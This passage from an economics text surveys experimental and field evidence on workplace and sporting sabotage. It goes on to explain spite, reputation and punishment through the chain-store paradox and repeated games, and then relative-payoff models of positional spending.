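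Some students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned this plus a $25 bonus for the best student in each group of eight. In one version of the bonus contest, only the experimenter's assessment counted. In another, pay and bonus depended on the average of eight assessments, seven of which came from the student's rivals.

A selfish student in the last version should report that all seven rivals produced nothing, since this takes no effort and gives him the best possible chance of the $25. But the students put down zero in only nine of about 280 counts. Still, more than half of the counts were wrong, and after adjusting for quality the students credited one another with 7.6 envelopes on average, compared with the letter carrier's 9.6. They were hardest on people who had done better than they had. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a student who finished four more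 envelopes than the person counting would get credit for a lead of three.

The bonus alone raised the average number of envelopes from 13.7 to 14.8. When rivals could mark each other down, the average fell to 12.3, below the level with no bonus. Nobody had touched anyone else's envelopes, so the students must have done less work. Only 60 per cent of students expected an honest count. Once Carpenter and colleagues allowed for this expectation, they found no remaining drop in quality-adjusted output.

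The two clerks would not have reacted this way, since each chooses an effort of 2 however much sabotage he expects. But the students' basic pay also depended on their rivals' reports, so a student who expected the others to deny him credit for an envelope had less reason to stuff it. Homo economicus would have worked less too. Firms can face the same problem when they let colleagues' ratings influence bonuses, a practice that Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025) examine in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*.

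### Fouls, judo penalties and unhelpful colleagues

Sport is useful for studying sabotage outside the laboratory because officials record who harmed whom. The football authorities came close to running an experiment when they raised the reward for a win from two league points to three. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the effect in Spain, using another competition between the same teams, where the rewards had not changed, as a comparison. Teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls, but they scored no more goals overall. Like the clerks, they seem to have put more effort into both getting ahead and holding the other side back, with the two cancelling out.

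The measure of sabotage is weak. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that field studies have to rely on proxies, in this case defenders and yellow cards, and taking the ball off an attacker is a normal part of a defender's job.

A 2009 judo rule reduced the punishment for sabotage by letting a fighter commit one minor offence, such as illegally blocking an attack, without a penalty. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues compared 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships and found considerably more of these offences after the change. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of them, and higher-ranked fighters suffered more. That fits the idea that the ablest competitors are sabotaged most, although a judo fighter has only one opponent to choose from. German football data show a similar pattern. A weaker player gains less from honest effort and so has more reason to foul.

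Sabotage should also be more common in close contests, where a small act is more likely to change the result. In handicap races, better horses carry extra weight to make the race closer. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury found that in 9,646 British races from 2010, jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in handicaps than in other races. Spanish footballers were generally less likely to be sent off when one side was well ahead.

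Workplace evidence is thinner. Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, used a 1988 survey of employees at 23 Australian workplaces, mostly factories. Employees reported whether their fellow workers, rather than they themselves, refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery. Of 723 employees in 82 work groups, 405 said this never happened and 63 said it happened frequently or very frequently.

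To measure the prize, Drago and Garvey estimated each person's expected pay from their schooling, experience, occupation and so on, and treated anything above that as winnings from past promotions. Groups with bigger prizes were less helpful. Among long-serving workers, they estimate that raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week would cut the chance that a colleague never refused to lend tools from 52 per cent to 42 per cent. When they allow for the prize doing less harm where supervisors and workers met often, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. Their 1998 article also reports less help and more individual effort where promotion incentives are strong.

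People might also refuse to help because unequal pay offends them, but Drago and Garvey found that the general spread of wages in a group made no difference. Workers in groups with large prizes were also absent less often, which would be surprising if they were resentful. Still, refusing to share tools is very different from breaking a coworker's. And when Drago and Garvey compared only work groups within the same workplace, the effect on helping disappeared among long-serving workers, though it remained among newer ones.

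Brown and Heywood (2009), in *Helpless in finance*, surveyed finance workers on individual performance pay and found that those who said they did not help colleagues earned significantly more. So did those whose colleagues helped them. The survey cannot show that being unhelpful caused the higher pay, since the best-paid people may just be too busy to help.

### Sabotage in a call centre

In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) take the closest look at sabotage in an ordinary job. They hired 81 people in Chicago through an online job board to work one shift of two and a half hours, phoning possible donors to a charity. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

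Each worker had a list of people to call in order. Two out of three were "cold" contacts from the telephone directory, and the third was a "warm" contact who had recently given to the charity. About 7 per cent of warm calls produced a pledge, compared with 0.6 per cent of cold calls. The workers knew that anyone they marked as not at home would go back on the list for a caller on a later shift.

This made it easy for callers to cheat by skipping a cold number and ticking a box as if they had rung it. If a caller ticked "no answer", a colleague would have to waste time on the number later, which Flory and colleagues count as sabotage. If he ticked "disconnected", the number disappeared from the list, so he cheated his employer without burdening a colleague. He could do much more harm by striking off warm contacts he had not reached, so that his colleague would never get to call them. Flory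 and colleagues checked the lists against the phones' dialling records.

One group of 16 earned a flat $12 an hour. Another 16 earned $8 an hour, plus another $8 if they raised more in pledges than the colleague they were paired with, who also received their list. Flory and colleagues expected selfish workers in the second group to sabotage at every opportunity, because they gave up nothing by doing so and had little fear of getting caught.

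Five of the 16 workers on flat pay passed on at least one skipped number in this way, compared with 10 of the 16 on competitive pay. The groups are small, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. The evidence is stronger for false reports of all kinds, since 8 of the 16 workers on flat pay made at least one, compared with 15 of the 16 on competitive pay.

Most workers were therefore willing to cheat for money but had little interest in hurting each other. On competitive pay, 11 of the 16 removed a skipped number from the list at least once. About as many passed one on, although only passing it on would have slowed down their opponent. Removing warm numbers was a nastier trick and rarer still. Callers left 3,301 of them undialled and removed just 0.6 per cent of those.

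A third group of 32 workers got basic pay of $16 an hour, more than the advertisement had promised, and the winner of each pair still got $8 extra. The prize spread was the same as before, so a selfish worker would have cheated just as much. The share who made false reports fell from 94 to 69 per cent. Sabotage also fell, from 63 to about 47 per cent, though with so few workers that drop could easily be chance.

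The call centre also offered 17 other workers a choice between flat and competitive pay, and 16 of them took the flat wage. An average worker would expect to earn $12 an hour either way.

### Sabotage with nothing to win

Most people competing for a prize sabotage less than the selfish model predicts. Evidence for spite would have to come from sabotage where the model predicts none, and all three experiments include some sabotage of this kind.

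When employers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment paid everyone the same, workers still chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average, though nobody could win anything. This looks like spite, but it hurt only the employer, because the other workers' wages were fixed. Each worker who chose that much cost the employer about 34 talers a round and lost less than two. Because groups stayed together for 30 rounds, workers may have been trying to push a stingy employer into paying more, which would make the sabotage a means of gain. Mistakes could also explain part of it, since nobody could choose less than zero and any slip would count as sabotage. When the instructions used the word "sabotage", the average fell to 2.3.

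In the envelope experiment, students marked each other down by 0.95 of an envelope even when their reports had no effect on pay, compared with 2.03 when the reports counted. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that emotion explains 47 per cent of the sabotage and strategy the rest. That is a lot to conclude from one comparison, because the 0.95 is only just distinguishable from zero and the calculation assumes that emotion plays the same part whether or not money is at stake. The 0.95 is evidence of ill feeling, but it doesn't show how much anyone would pay to act on it, because marking someone down cost neither student any money.

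The evidence for spite is weakest for the flat-rate callers who passed on skipped numbers. They may have been bored or ticked the wrong box, and a colleague also on flat pay lost no money as a result.

In an experiment that Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval published in 2014, subjects received a fixed wage, yet when they could see how they ranked against one another, some spent money to damage other people's results. This is harder to explain by financial self-interest.

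## Can it be rational to carry out a threat that hurts both sides?

A saboteur hurts a rival to win a prize they both want. Other kinds of harm cost both sides money at the time and can be profitable only later, by changing what other people do. The usual example is predation, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a new competitor. Many economists used to think no sensible firm would try it, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) summarize their reasons in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. The price war costs the firm money, a competitor that knows the low prices are temporary can wait, and even if it leaves, another may arrive as soon as prices rise again.

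### Twenty towns

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten modeled this question as a game, which Trockel (1986) restates in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local businessman is deciding whether to open a rival shop. The businessmen decide one after another, and everyone can see what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival opens, the chain can either share the market with him or fight him with low prices.

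| What happens in a town | Chain earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out and uses his money elsewhere | 5 | 1 |
| The rival opens and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

Fighting costs the chain 2 and the rival 2, so it would be spite if there were only one town, but with 20 towns it looks like a good investment. Suppose the chain fights the first seven rivals, which deters the next nine from entering, and then shares the last four towns. It earns 0 from the fights, 45 from the nine towns its rivals stay out of, and 8 from the shared towns. The total is 53, compared with 40 if it shares every town.

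But the plan fails if everyone is rational and cares only about money. If the last rival opens, the chain earns 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, and it has no one left to scare off, so it shares. The last rival can work this out, so he opens. Since he will open whatever happens in the nineteenth town, a fight there would cost the chain 2 and gain nothing. The chain therefore shares that town too, and the nineteenth rival opens. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival opens, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

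Trockel asks what the eighth rival should do after watching the chain fight seven times. Backward induction implies that the rival should open anyway, because the chain will still be better off sharing the market than fighting. Selten found this hard to believe and called the result a paradox. He thought well-informed people would not follow the argument, and attributed this to the limits of human reasoning.

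### When no town is the last

The induction starts from the last town, so it cannot be used if there is no last town. Suppose there is a new town every year, without end, and the chain values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. The discount factor δ is close to 1 for a patient firm and close to 0 for an impatient one.

Suppose also that rivals stay out as long as the chain has never shared a market, but that if it shares even once, every later rival opens. If someone opens a shop and the chain fights him, it earns nothing this year and 5 every year after that, which is worth

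5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ / (1 − δ)

If the firm shares, it earns 2 this year and 2 every year after that, which is worth 2 / (1 − δ). Fighting is at least as good when 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. A firm would give in only if it valued next year's dollar at less than 40 cents, and hardly any firm is that impatient.

The threshold rises if rivals are harder to convince. If the chain had to fight three years running before anyone believed it, it would earn nothing for three years and 5 a year afterwards. Fighting would then be worthwhile only if 5δ³ ≥ 2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.74.

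The rivals are also acting rationally, since a rival that expects a fight earns 1 by staying out and 0 by opening. Once the chain has shared a market, it has no reason to fight again, because fighting would no longer deter rivals.

However, Milgrom and Roberts point out that the endless game has many other equilibria, including one in which the chain never fights and every rival opens a shop. So fighting can be rational when δ ≥ 0.4, but a rational chain won't necessarily fight. In the equilibrium where it would fight, no rival opens a shop, so there are no price wars to observe.

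### A small doubt about the chain

Even with a known last town, the induction works only if every rival is certain that the chain would rather share than fight, and certain that all the others are certain of it too. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, model rivals who have a slight doubt. There is a small probability, p, that the chain is "strong", meaning that it does better by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because it has unusually low costs or a boss who enjoys being tough. Otherwise it is an ordinary firm with Selten's payoffs. Only the chain knows which it is.

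With Selten's payoffs, a rival who opens in the last town gets 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if it fights. A strong chain fights and an ordinary one shares, so the rival can expect 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the chain is strong. He gets 1 by staying out, so he opens if p is below 1/2.

In the town before that, an ordinary chain has to think about the last rival. Suppose p is below 1/2. If everyone expects an ordinary chain to share, the last rival would conclude from a fight that the chain was strong and stay out, so an ordinary chain could earn 0 + 5 by fighting instead of 2 + 2 by sharing. But if everyone expects an ordinary chain to fight, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would open, leaving the chain with only 0 + 2.

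So in equilibrium an ordinary chain sometimes fights, just often enough that anyone who sees a fight puts the chance of a strong chain at 1/2. The last rival then does equally well by opening or staying out. He stays out two-thirds of the time, which leaves an ordinary chain with an average of 4 whether it fights or shares. For a fight to raise the probability of a strong chain from p to 1/2, the overall chance of a fight must be 2p. The second-last rival therefore expects 2 × (1 − 2p) from opening, so he opens only if p is below 1/4.

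Each extra town halves this figure. With ten towns left it is 1/1,024, so a rival who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong will stay out. In Selten's 20 towns, that keeps out the first eleven rivals. If one of the first ten opened by mistake, even an ordinary chain would fight him, because giving in would reveal that it was ordinary. The chain still has to be patient, with the same threshold of 0.4. Below that, an ordinary chain gives in to the first rival who opens.

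Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different source of uncertainty. Their rivals think there is a small chance that the firm follows a rule of always fighting. In one example, a rival earns 1 if the firm shares the market, 0 if it fights, and at least 0.75 by staying out. If the chance is one in a thousand, a firm that always fights will meet at most four challengers, however many markets it has. If the chance is one in a billion, the limit rises only to fourteen. Fighting works as long as it leaves challengers worse off than they would have been elsewhere, even if it drives none of them out of business.

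Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition authorities shouldn't dismiss accusations of predation as implausible when a firm has several similar markets. They cite early twentieth-century government inquiries in Britain and the United States, which found that shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. But they admit it is hard to tell whether the lines were trying to warn off anyone else.

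In these models, a credible threat mostly prevents the fight. Long price wars are more likely when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also model a single rival who can enter repeatedly and whose payoffs the chain does not know for certain. Each side loses money during the fight but carries on because the other may be about to give in. Although both are maximising their own profit, they can end up worse off than if they had shared the market from the start.

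This explanation is weak on where the doubt comes from. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an economist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) came close to proving this in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They showed that varying the kind of irrationality players suspect in one another, while keeping its probability tiny, can reproduce all the outcomes possible in an endlessly repeated game. To predict whether a particular firm will fight, an economist therefore needs to know what its rivals suspect.

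### Why punish if it costs you?

The chain store fights to influence competitors it has not faced yet. Two people who keep dealing with each other can also have a selfish reason to punish, even when punishing hurts the punisher too.

Suppose two farmers draw water from the same channel every week. If both take their fair share, each earns $40. A farmer who takes too much earns $70 and leaves the other with $10. Either farmer can also block the channel. A farmer who does this loses $10, and the other earns nothing however much water he tries to take. If both block it, each loses $10.

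They could deter cheating with a simple rule. If either takes too much, both block the channel for one week and then go back to sharing. If either fails to block it, the week of blocking starts again.

A farmer who takes too much gains $30 now and loses $50 next week, when he pays $10 instead of earning $40. He won't do it if he values a dollar next week at 60 cents or more today. The rule also gives both farmers, including the one who took too much, a reason to carry out the punishment. Refusing to block the channel saves $10 this week but leads to another week of blocking, which costs $50.

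Fudenberg and Maskin prove that when two sufficiently patient players repeat any game forever, an arrangement of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on him.

Larger groups need a different arrangement, because there may be no way for everyone to punish everyone else at once. The others can punish the offender together for a while, and afterwards each of them gets slightly more than if they hadn't punished. This requires rewarding the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which this is impossible, because all three players always receive the same payoff.

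A selfish person can therefore have a reason to harm someone else even when doing so hurts both of them. But the same theory also allows the farmers to take too much water every week and never punish anyone. If the rule works perfectly, nobody breaks it and nobody has to block the channel. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls the justification for this kind of punishment elegant but perhaps less convincing than a simpler explanation, that people enjoy hurting those who have hurt them. To explain an actual punishment as self-interest, an economist also has to explain why the threat failed, perhaps because the offender wasn't sure anyone would carry it out.

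### Being vengeful and looking vengeful

If Ben could have committed himself in the ultimatum game to refusing anything less than $99, and Ann had known this, she would have offered him $99 and kept $1. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can commit people in this way.

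Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing $50 worth of apples from an orchard. Taking him to court would cost the owner $80 in lost work and wouldn't bring back the apples, so a selfish owner wouldn't sue. The thief knows this, so he takes the apples. If the thief knew the owner was vengeful and would sue anyway, he would leave the apples alone, and the owner would lose neither the apples nor the $80.

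A vengeful temper is expensive if it doesn't deter thieves. An owner who sues over stolen apples ends up $130 worse off, while a selfish owner, who lets the matter drop, loses $50. If a fraction q of would-be thieves steal from the vengeful owner anyway, he loses an average of 130q dollars per would-be thief. He does better than the selfish owner only if q is below about 38 per cent.

This gives a selfish person a reason to wish that he were vengeful, but not a reason to sue. Once the apples are gone, suing would lose him another $80, and if no future thief will hear about the case, it would be spite. Sobel leaves this kind of commitment out of his list of explanations based on maximisation and equilibrium, because the standard theory requires people to do what is best for them at the time they act. Homo economicus can't decide to care about revenge, although evolution or upbringing may have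 given real people a taste for it.

The owner would do even better to look vengeful without being vengeful. He could paint "I prosecute thieves" on his gate, shout at anyone who walked past, and then do nothing when someone robbed him. If enough owners did this, thieves would stop believing any of them, and the owners who really were vengeful would lose their protection too. Frank argues that real anger shows in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. This may be true when people meet face to face, but it helps an owner less if thieves see only his sign.

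In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain store can pretend to be strong because a few firms might really be strong. To keep up the pretence, it has to fight any rival that opens early on, even though fighting loses it money. Only a strong chain still fights in the last town.

### Is everyday spite really an investment?

Defenders of homo economicus can explain apparent spite as an attempt to build a reputation. This explanation is hard to disprove, but it works only if someone who matters to the spiteful person finds out what he did, there are enough future dealings to make up for his loss, and people take the act as a sign of how he will behave next time.

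The driver who rams a stranger's car meets none of these conditions very well. The other drivers on the road don't know who he is and will probably never see him again. The people most likely to learn his name are the police and his insurers, and neither will treat him better for it, so anger is a more plausible explanation for his behaviour than strategy.

In other cases, the motive is less clear. Sobel imagines an executive called Paul, whose boss, Marsha, fires him when business is bad. Paul destroys important documents on his last day, then sabotages the company's computer files for six months before he gets caught. If he is trying to impress future employers or friends, he should want them to know about it, and he should be less likely to do it if he is close to retirement. If he is angry, his age shouldn't matter much, and he has no need to publicize what he did. He should care more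 about whether Marsha had any choice and how she treated him.

These predictions can count against a particular story about Paul, but someone can usually make up another, perhaps that he wanted only one person to know. Sobel writes, "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible".

Experiments can remove the incentive to build a reputation by using anonymous, one-off games. If a subject plays several games, his later partners must not learn what he did in the earlier ones. Ideally, even the experimenters should be unable to link a decision to a name, in case the subject wants to impress them.

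In some experiments, people who accept a loss to hurt others may be trying to influence how others behave later. Harbring and Irlenbusch's tournament left room for this by keeping workers with the same employer throughout. Alvin Roth's ultimatum experiment left much less room, because responders in the final round, like the chain store in the twentieth town, had nobody left to influence.

The remaining defence is that people bring their habits into the laboratory. In ordinary life they usually meet again, so refusing a low offer may be a good rule, and they may follow it in the experiment without thinking. This could well explain where the behaviour comes from. But homo economicus would notice that the rule was costing him money and drop it, whereas Roth's responders were still refusing offers in the last round.

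## How do relative payoffs differ from absolute payoffs?

An agent's absolute payoff is what he gets, and his relative payoff is how that compares with what other people get. Someone who maximises his relative payoff can act very differently from someone who maximises his absolute payoff, even in the same game with the same stakes. Responders who turn down money in the ultimatum game may want something besides money for themselves, such as not finishing far behind the proposer.

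### A game where cooperating always pays

Two players sit on either side of a screen, and each presses a button to cooperate or defect. They win these amounts, in cents:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4 each | 1 for the first, 3 for the second |
| First player defects | 3 for the first, 1 for the second | 0 each |

A player who wants as much money as possible cooperates. If the other player cooperates, he gets 4 cents by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, he gets 1 cent by cooperating and nothing by defecting. Mutual cooperation also earns the pair the most, 8 cents in total, so game theorists call this a harmony game.

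Now suppose the first player only wants to finish as far ahead as he can. What matters to him is his lead, meaning his own winnings minus the other player's:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 0 | −2 |
| First player defects | 2 | 0 |

A player who cares only about his relative payoff does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting gives him a 2-cent lead instead of a tie if the other cooperates, and a tie instead of a 2-cent deficit if the other defects. Cooperating, which is the dominant choice for absolute payoffs, is now dominated. If both players think this way, both defect and earn nothing. They tie, as they would have if both had cooperated and earned 4 cents each.

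J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and their colleagues ran this game with students in a study published in 1960. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay on these experiments, reports that at least one player defected in 72 per cent of plays. Sun's *Economics Can Explain the Real World with Two Fixes* reports that nearly half of the players defected. The two figures are roughly consistent if the players chose independently. Minas and his colleagues concluded that the students were partly trying to maximise the difference between their own winnings and their partner's.

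The students may have had other reasons for defecting. Each defection cost them only a cent, and early experimenters did not routinely check that subjects understood the payoffs. They also played repeatedly, so some may have defected to get back at a partner who had defected earlier.

Homo economicus would defect too if the experimenters had promised $10 to whoever finished ahead, to be shared in a tie. Defecting would then be worth far more than the cent it cost, and what is spite without the prize would count as sabotage.

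### How much is it worth to take a dollar from someone?

Hardly anyone cares only about the lead. Someone who cares about it will usually want the money as well, and economists can write the mixture as

U = own payoff − θ × other's payoff

The spite weight, θ (theta), is the most a person would pay, in dollars, to reduce someone else's payoff by one dollar. Homo economicus has a θ of 0, and a person who cares only about his lead over the other person has a θ of 1. Someone with a θ of 0.1 would pay up to ten cents to make the other person a dollar poorer.

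To find out when someone defects in the cooperation game, put the payoffs into the formula. If his partner cooperates, he gets 4 − 4θ by cooperating and 3 − θ by defecting. He defects if

3 − θ > 4 − 4θ, which means θ > 1/3

If his partner defects, he gets 1 − 3θ by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he again defects if θ is above 1/3. The threshold is the same in both cases because defecting always costs him 1 cent and his partner 3 cents.

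The same reasoning covers any costly harm. Suppose a person with w dollars can pay c to destroy d of another person's o dollars. He does it if

(w − c) − θ(o − d) > w − θo

The w and θo terms cancel, which leaves θd > c. The player does harm when the damage multiplied by his spite weight is greater than the cost. In the earlier game, where a player could pay $1 to destroy $5 of a stranger's money, he does so if his θ is above 0.2. If the harm is free, any θ above zero is enough.

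The rule also gives a minimum spite weight for refusals in the ultimatum game. A responder who turns down $3 out of $10 must have a θ above 3/7, or about 0.43. Turning down $4.50 requires a θ above about 0.82, and turning down an even split requires one above 1. If the responder refused out of anger, the figure applies only to that proposer, and his θ towards everyone else might be zero.

The formula also assumes that a person enjoys being ahead as much as he minds being behind. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* analyzes a version where only being behind matters to him. Such a player always cooperates with a partner who cooperates, because he gets nothing from being ahead. If he cooperated with a defector, he would finish 2 cents behind, so he defects too if each cent of disadvantage bothers him more than half as much as losing a cent of his own. If the two bother him equally, he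 cooperates only if he thinks his partner is more likely than not to cooperate. So a player can defect because he fears falling behind, even if he has no wish to get ahead.

### Why two rivals cannot both gain

If one player is 2 cents ahead, the other is 2 cents behind, so their leads always add up to zero. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) uses this fact to turn any game where two players have the same options and payoffs into a zero-sum game, in which one player can gain only what the other loses. One example is the cooperation game with a smaller reward for defecting alone, 2 cents instead of 3. Cooperating is still the best choice for anyone who wants money, but players who care only about the lead still end up with nothing.

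The difference matters for trade because people normally trade when both expect to gain. Two traders who cared only about their lead over each other could never find a deal that pleased both. If one gained more, the other would object, and if they gained equally, neither would have a reason to trade.

Weaker feelings can also prevent a deal. Suppose an agreement would pay a businesswoman $1 and her rival $1 billion. Homo economicus would sign it, but she would refuse if her θ were above one-billionth, though a θ that small would hardly make her spiteful by ordinary standards.

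If a deal gives one person a gain of a and the other a gain of b, both accept only if a > θb and b > θa, so the smaller gain has to be more than θ times the larger one. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country $10 billion richer and its rival $30 billion richer, and each has a θ of 0.5. The first country refuses because it counts the rival's gain as a loss of $15 billion. If the rival hands over $5 billion, the gains become $15 billion and $25 billion, and both sign.

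David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both become richer by specialising and trading, even if one of them is better at making everything. That remains true however people feel about each other, but economists who conclude that both countries will be happier assume that neither minds how much the other gains.

Some scholars of international relations think states care about relative payoffs. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* cites the 1994 agreement in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. Both sides stood to gain, yet the agreement collapsed, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. However, a government that fears attack has a selfish reason to care about its strength compared with its rival's, so this example is poor evidence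 of spite.

Rivalry also does less damage to trade when traders compare themselves with people outside the trade as well as with each other. Suppose two of three farmers swap land and each gains $30. The average gain among the three is $20, so the two who traded each rise $10 relative to the average and the third falls $20. These relative changes still add up to zero, but the two farmers who had to agree to the swap are both pleased with it.

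### Spending to keep up

Economists have long known that people judge what they have by what others have. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a respectable labourer would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt", though the Greeks and Romans had managed without linen. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich buy expensive things to display their wealth, which he called conspicuous consumption, and that everyone else copies them as far as they can afford to.

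James Duesenberry put the idea into a formula in 1949, in which a person's utility depends on his own consumption divided by a weighted total of other people's, with more weight on the people he compares himself with most (Truyts 2010, *Social Status in Economic Theory*). If everyone's consumption doubles, the ratio stays the same and nobody is any happier.

Fred Hirsch pointed out in 1976 that comparison with other people matters a lot for goods like clothes, cars and houses, which he called "positional goods", and less for time with the family, insurance or safety at work. He also noticed that competition for status is zero-sum, because when one person moves up a place, somebody else moves down, and he wrote that "Consumers, taken together, did not get what they ordered".

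Robert Frank showed in 1985 how concern for rank changes what people buy. In his model, consumers care about how much they have and about their rank in one visible good. Without the concern for rank, a person would divide his money so that the last dollar he spent on each good gave him the same satisfaction. But a dollar spent on the visible good also helps him overtake someone, so he moves money into it from things other people can't see. If everyone does this, nobody's rank changes, and they all have less left for the things they would otherwise have bought.

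An example in *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) can be used to calculate the waste. In the model, people who don't compare themselves with others spend half their income on visible goods. Suppose instead that they care how far their visible spending is above or below the average, with a weight of 0.5 on this comparison, and that average income is $50,000. Everyone then spends $5,000 more on visible goods, whatever their income. They end up exactly as far from the average as if nobody had cared, with $5,000 less to spend on everything else.

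A negative externality is a cost that one person's choice puts on others, such as pollution. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, defines a positional externality as one that arises when new purchases change the standard by which people judge what others already have. For example, suppose two equally good candidates, each in a $100 suit, apply for a job that is worth $4,000 to each of them. If one buys a $500 suit instead, he spends an extra $400 and his chance of getting the job rises from 50 to 65 per cent, which is worth $600 to him. The other candidate can then restore her even chance by doing the same, which is also worth $600 to her. Once she does, both have the same chance as before, but each is $400 poorer.

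Frank argues that such costs can spread from the rich to people who never meet them. When the richest families build bigger houses, the families just below them do too, and so on down the income scale, in what he calls an expenditure cascade. In the United States the median new house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, though the median family's real income hardly changed. Frank and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts, using the ratio of a family's income near the top of each district to the median family's income. Each one-point increase in this ratio went with a median house price about $38,000 higher, after allowing for median income and a few other factors. That is a large difference, since the median price averaged just under $125,000. A cascade could explain it, but rich families may also have been outbidding others for scarce land.

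### Should other people's envy count as a cost?

Critics object that if a man feels worse because his neighbour has bought a better car, the problem is his envy. They worry that if governments treat such feelings as harm, people will complain more instead of learning to live with their envy.

Frank agrees up to a point. He imagines a town where some people would pay a total of $1,000 to wear purple shirts and others would pay $2,000 not to see them. An economist who compared only these totals would ban the shirts, but Frank would allow them because people value the freedom to choose their clothes, and those who dislike purple may get used to it or look elsewhere. He suggests that if the harm from falling behind were purely psychological, it might be best to let people deal with it themselves.

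But Frank says many of the costs are tangible. American schools get much of their money from local property taxes, so parents who can't afford an average-priced house in their area may have to send their children to a worse school. A driver in a small car is about five times as likely to die in a collision if the other vehicle is one of the heaviest sport utility vehicles. These people would be worse off even if they envied no one. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, just as a noisy factory can ruin the doctor's practice next door. Frank proposes higher income taxes on top earners, which would work like a charge on pollution and leave people free to choose what they buy.

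His reply works well for schools, jobs and road safety, where people who fall behind lose something they would want anyway. It works less well for the pure display that Veblen described. It also implies that much positional spending can occur without any special feelings about other people. The candidate who buys a $500 suit could have a θ of zero, since wanting the job is reason enough to buy it.

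### Gap, ratio or rank?

The models measure position in different ways. A person may care about the gap between himself and others, as in the formula with θ, about the ratio, as in Duesenberry's, or about his rank, as in Frank's 1985 model. Consider someone who earns $50,000 and compares himself with two neighbours:

| | Gap from the average of the three | Ratio to the average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
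| The neighbours earn $30,000 and $100,000 | −$10,000 | 0.83 | Second |
| The richer neighbour's income doubles | −$43,333 | 0.54 | Second |
| All three incomes double | −$20,000 | 0.83 | Second |

If the rich neighbour gets richer, the middle one is affected under the first two measures but not under the third. Hopkins finds the same in his models. When people care only about rank, each of them spends just enough to stay ahead of the people below, so extra income at the top changes nothing further down. Frank's 1985 formula therefore can't produce the cascades he described in 2004, which require people to care how far ahead of them others are.

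The measures also lead to different predictions about inequality. Suppose a government makes incomes more equal while the average stays the same. If people care about rank, competition gets worse for many of them, because a little extra spending overtakes more people when incomes are close together. If they compare themselves with the average, nothing changes. If they care only about how far they are behind those above them, Hopkins shows that people at most income levels are better off than people with the same income in a less equal society. Knowing only that people care about relative position is therefore not enough to predict whether equality will make them happier. Hopkins's *Inequality, Happiness and Relative Concerns* makes a similar point about the models economists use in laboratories and in studies of happiness.

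The choice of measure also affects how much someone will pay to harm another person. Someone with a fixed θ will pay the same price to destroy a dollar whoever is richer. Someone who cares only about the ratio of his income to another person's will pay c to destroy d if c/d is less than that ratio. If he earns $50,000 and the other person earns $100,000, he will pay up to 50 cents to destroy a dollar of her income. With the same preference, she would pay up to $2 to destroy a dollar of his, because a dollar is a smaller share of her income. It seems unlikely that people generally become more willing to do harm the further ahead they are, which is a reason to doubt the pure ratio formula. Someone who cares only about rank would pay nothing to destroy part of a rival's income unless doing so let him overtake her.

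### When does wanting to be ahead lead to harm?

As Sun points out, a person can gain on his rivals by doing better himself or by making them do worse. Positional concern gives him a reason for both. Suppose a carpenter values a dollar of his own at a dollar, and each dollar he gains on his neighbour at another 25 cents. His utility is

own payoff + 0.25 × (own payoff − neighbour's payoff) = 1.25 × own payoff − 0.25 × neighbour's payoff

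Dividing by 1.25 gives the earlier formula with a θ of 0.2. So anyone who cares about the gap has a positive spite weight and would harm his neighbour if he lost little enough by doing so. But a positive θ alone does not lead him to do harm, because he would usually lose too much.

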